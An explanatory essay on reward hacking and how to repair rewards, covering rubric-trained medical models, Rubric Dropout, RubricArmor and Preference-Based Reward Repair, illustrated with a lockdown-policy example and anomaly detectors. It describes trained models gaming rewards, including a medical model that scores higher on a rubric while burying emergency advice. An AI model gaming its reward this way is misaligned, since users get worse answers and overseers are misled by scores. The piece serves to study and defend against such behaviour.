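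*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a model trained to answer medical questions, with a weighted sum of rubric criteria as its reward. The criteria were sound, but the weighted sum was the problem. The trained model met more of the criteria, yet its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged by separate criteria from physicians. In its answer about one emergency, the advice to call 911 came only after 2,165 characters.

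For example, suppose calling an ambulance is worth 10 points and each of ten minor pieces of advice is worth 2. A response that gives all the minor advice but omits the ambulance scores 20, while one that mentions the ambulance and gives four minor pieces scores 18. The paper groups the criteria into a few broader dimensions and changes how they combine. This happens once, before training, so some faults in a fixed rubric can be corrected without waiting for new responses.

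Two other proposals also avoid rewriting the rubric in response to the model's behaviour during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to rely on a fixed template. *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates how a model might exploit a rubric, then repairs it. The simulation automates asking how someone who cared only about the score would behave. By contrast, *CARE* (2026) argues for updating rubrics during training because new ways to exploit them can emerge.

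Rubric writers can easily revise their rubrics as they go because they can get new responses within seconds and without danger. A city can't gather data on new lockdowns that quickly or safely, so the more useful lesson for it is that agents exploit missing criteria and weighted sums even when sensible people wrote the criteria.

### Repairing a reward with a few rollouts

A designer can combine both approaches by building the reward from judgements first and then correcting it with rollouts. Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), the method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, does the second part. It needs a reward that a person has specified and a reference policy, which might imitate what cities did in the past. It then repeats these steps:

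1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Run this policy and the reference policy, and ask a person to compare trajectories from one with trajectories from the other.
3. Learn a correction, which a neural network computes for each step, and add it to the original reward.

Here is a made-up example with four lockdown plans:

| Plan | Original reward | Value to the health officer |
| --- | --- | --- |
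| Tighten before anyone is infected | 10 | 2 |
| Tighten when infections rise | 8 | 9 |
| Do what other cities did (reference) | 5 | 6 |
| Never tighten | 3 | 1 |

The first policy tightens restrictions before anyone is infected. The health officer prefers the reference plan, so the method lowers the reward for tightening early to below 5. The next policy tightens restrictions when infections rise. She prefers this policy to the reference plan, and the reward already ranks it higher, so the method doesn't change the reward. Two comparisons are enough to find the best plan because the original reward was mostly right.

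The method could also have satisfied the first answer by raising the reference plan above 10. The next policy would then have copied the reference plan and missed the best one. To avoid this, PBRR adds two penalties to the usual Bradley-Terry loss:

> loss = preference loss + λ₁ × L⁺ + λ₂ × L⁻

L⁺ is the average squared correction to trajectories in pairs that the original reward ranked correctly. L⁻ is the average squared correction to the preferred trajectory in pairs that it ranked wrongly. Penalizing both encourages the method to change only the trajectories that the original reward overrated. Both penalties weaken as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so the method can eventually fix other errors.

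However, the method can miss a plan that the original reward underrated. Suppose a fifth plan has an original reward of 4 and a value of 12. Once the policy tightens when infections rise, it beats the reference plan and every answer agrees with the reward, so nothing leads the method to try the fifth plan.

### How many preferences the repair took

The researchers tested PBRR on the lockdown, insulin and traffic tasks and on the tomato world. The number of preferences per round depended on the task:

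| Task | Trajectories from each policy | Preferences per round | After two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tomatoes | 19 | 361 | 722 |
| Traffic | 19 | 361 | 722 |
| Insulin | 39 | 1,521 | 3,042 |
| Lockdown | 79 | 6,241 | 12,482 |

PBRR was compared with several other methods, including one that learned the whole reward from scratch. All the methods that learned from preferences received the same number per round. After two rounds, PBRR's policies were much better than every other method's on three tasks, and on traffic they were about as good as those learned from scratch. Learning from scratch sometimes caught up with enough preferences, but its policies often got worse again as more preferences were added. In the tomato world, it was still failing after 1,800 preferences, two and a half times as many as PBRR had used when it took the lead.

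The comparison seems fair, because the method that started from scratch also received trajectories from the reference policy. PBRR also beat a method that kept the original reward and penalized distance from the reference policy, even though the researchers chose that penalty's settings using the true reward.

One round of lockdown preferences covers 6,241 pairs, which would still take a person 52 hours at 30 seconds each. But these pairs involve only 158 trajectories, and a person could rank all of them with about 1,000 well-chosen comparisons, or a little over eight hours. The researchers didn't try to find the smallest number that would work. Programs with access to the true reward supplied all the answers, so nobody knows how well people would do. In the tomato world, PBRR did worse when the answers were much noisier.

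PBRR repaired a lockdown reward whose illness penalty was 20 times too small, the kind of error that bad comparisons could cause. After one round, it also repaired a traffic reward with no term for speed. Its correction can depend on anything recorded at each step, so it can make up for a feature that the designer forgot. PBRR failed in the tomato world when the original reward was a random neural network, so the starting reward has to contain some useful information.

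A reward built from judgements, such as one from EARS, should be a good starting point, but nobody has tested this combination.

The "few rollouts" include only those that people judge. For each round of the lockdown task, the researchers trained a policy on 384,000 simulated days, or 2,000 complete lockdowns. A city couldn't use PBRR without a simulator or a way to train from recordings.

The paper proves that if the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The policy maximizes the repaired reward, so its trajectories score at least as high under that reward as the reference policy's. A person has already compared those trajectories and the reward fits her answers, so she must rank them the same way. The proof assumes that she makes no mistakes, judges trajectories by regret and compares every possible pair, and that the reward fits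 all her answers. The guarantee is also weak if the reference policy is bad. PBRR worked about as well with a random reference policy in the tests, but the proof then guarantees only that the result is no worse than random.

### What to watch in the first run

The designer should start in a simulator if there is one. Otherwise, she could limit the first run to one district and a few weeks, with someone ready to override the policy.

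A good first check is to compare each feature's total under the trained policy with the amounts in the questions. If the health officer answered questions about up to 20 changes of stage and the policy makes 90, her answers are weak evidence of whether she would accept 90. A return far above that of any plan people considered good is another reason to inspect the policy, because it may come from a loophole.

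The designer should also record what the reward doesn't measure. In the traffic task, the average speed looked excellent while some cars never left the ramp. Recording the longest wait would have revealed this immediately. For a lockdown, she could record how many people were infected each time the city tightened restrictions. The objectives she dropped because no sensor could measure them are worth checking by hand, for instance by phoning care homes to ask about loneliness.

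The health officer should then compare some of the policy's trajectories with those of a reference policy, one she already trusts, without seeing the returns. PBRR's results suggest that such pairs are especially useful. A similar method did much worse. It did not use the reference policy and instead chose pairs by how uncertain its reward networks were. In the tomato world, it kept choosing trajectories that all headed for the same corner.

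Twenty good runs are only weak evidence that a policy is safe. If it does something terrible in one run out of 20 on average, there is still a 36% chance that it won't happen in any of the 20 runs.

Automated detectors can help decide which policies need a closer look. Pan and colleagues tested simple ones that measure how differently a new policy and a trusted one would act in the same situations. They scored each detector by the chance that it rated a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing would score 50%. On the lockdown task, detectors that averaged the difference over all days scored 45% and 60%, while one that used the gap between the largest and smallest daily differences scored 88%. This may be because a bad lockdown policy can act normally on most days and very differently on a few. But the test included only 13 lockdown policies, and every detector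 scored below 60% on at least one task, so a low suspicion score doesn't justify skipping the other checks.

It also helps to save the policy at several points in training and check each version, since behaviour can change abruptly. In a simulator, the designer can train a larger network for longer than she plans to and see whether worse behaviour appears.

These checks should be repeated if the policy is trained further. In the PBRR experiments, new policies trained on the repaired rewards performed close to the best possible on the lockdown, insulin and traffic tasks. Much longer training improved the lockdown policy further but eventually made the insulin policy worse. The PBRR paper recommends training for the same number of steps as during the repair.
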